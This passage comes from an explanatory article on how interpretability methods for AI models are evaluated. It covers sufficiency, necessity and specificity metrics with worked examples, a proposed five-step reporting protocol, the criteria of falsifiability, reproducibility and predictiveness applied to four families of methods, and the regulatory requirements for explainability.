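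$$\text{Necessity}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[M(f(x_{[S\leftarrow\tilde h_S]}))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[M(f(x))\big]},$$

$$\text{Sufficiency}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[M(f(x_{[\bar S\leftarrow\tilde h_{\bar S}]}))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[M(f(x))\big]}.$$

The model that outputs the larger of two inputs shows why it helps to report both sufficiency and necessity. Suppose both inputs are 1, the replacement value is 0 and $M$ is the output. If an explanation includes only $x_1$, its sufficiency is $1/1=1$, because $x_1$ alone gives the full output. Its necessity is $1-1/1=0$, because $x_2$ keeps the output at 1 when $x_1$ is replaced. An explanation that includes both inputs scores 1 on both measures. High sufficiency with low necessity therefore reveals the redundancy that single deletion missed.

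Sufficiency and necessity scores are harder to interpret when an ablated model can still do fairly well by chance. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, and falls to 50% with every component ablated. An empty circuit then has a sufficiency of $50/90$, or 0.56, and the entire model has a necessity of only 0.44. Mueller and colleagues avoid this in their circuit benchmark by subtracting the performance of the fully ablated model. Barez and colleagues instead recommend comparing each result with random sets of components of the same size, which would also reveal the problem.

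Specificity is the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and on a set of control behaviours. If the effect on the target is 3 and the effects on two controls are 1 each, specificity is $3/5=0.6$. With two controls that the intervention does not affect, specificity would be 1. A team could improve its score just by choosing convenient controls, unless the field also agreed on which controls to use.

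The full protocol has five steps:

1. State the model, the layers, the behaviour and what would count as success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions or single neurons.
3. Apply the method several times with different random seeds and settings.
4. Measure all five dimensions.
5. Report all of them, along with failures and behaviour that remains unexplained.

This would make selective reporting harder, which answers one of Casper's main complaints. It would not produce a leaderboard, because the protocol has no rule for combining the dimensions. If one method is more complete and another more stable, the reader has to decide which matters more. The recommended measures also vary by type of method, and include whether features recur across seeds for SAEs and side effects for steering.

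Barez and colleagues say that their formulas are not the only correct ones and that thresholds for success may be arbitrary. They also warn that running every test could require too many resources for large studies, that experiments with people are slow and subjective, and that a method may do well on one task and badly on another. They offer the framework as a starting point for standardisation. It would be useful even without agreement on a single score, because readers could see which tests a method had failed.

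### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

In a related proposal, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask that researchers' claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A targeted test must be able to prove a claim wrong, and the claim must hold up across repeated runs and small changes and predict what will happen under new conditions. Barez is also an author of this proposal and of Orgad and colleagues' paper, so the three do not come from entirely separate groups.

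Their main example is a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor". One unit inside it causes the masculine word. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The unit might then represent "doctor", meaning the model infers gender from profession, or it might represent "male". Both explanations fit all the training data and would be perfectly reproducible on it. Their predictions differ only on new cases, such as a female doctor or a male nurse. If the unit responds to the female doctor but not to the male nurse, it represents the profession.

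Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models base their outputs on concepts that experts named in advance. Attention maps show which words a model copies information from. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to predict a property, such as a sentence's length, from a model's internal values.

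None of the four meets all three standards. The ratings are the authors' judgments, with no set threshold between "maybe" and "yes". For SAEs, the authors cite a feature linked to refusing requests. Researchers had identified it from chat-format conversations, but it did not carry over when the model processed ordinary web text.

These standards are close to what Olah and colleagues wanted in 2020, but bring back some of the measurement problems. Lee and colleagues hope, for example, that the arrangement of concepts among a model's internal values could predict its failures on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers could measure that arrangement by the angles between groups of values, their number of dimensions or the distances between them, and each would give a different prediction. Lee and colleagues do not choose among these measures, and they accept that the quality of a prediction depends on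 which one it uses.

### What regulators ask for

Legislators have started to require explanations even though the field has not agreed on a metric. Orgad and colleagues report that the European Union's AI Act requires explainability for high-risk systems. The EU's data protection law also restricts automated decisions with significant effects and requires safeguards, including a right to human intervention. The US lending rules discussed earlier require accurate reasons for a refusal but let lenders choose their methods.

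Compliance was a goal for only three of the 34 people in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, so regulation has apparently not yet given most users a reason to settle on one test. Regulators may also need to verify that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, which none of the current metrics can do. Most tests score an explanation of a behaviour that someone has already noticed or planted. Orgad and colleagues consider this kind of verification largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.
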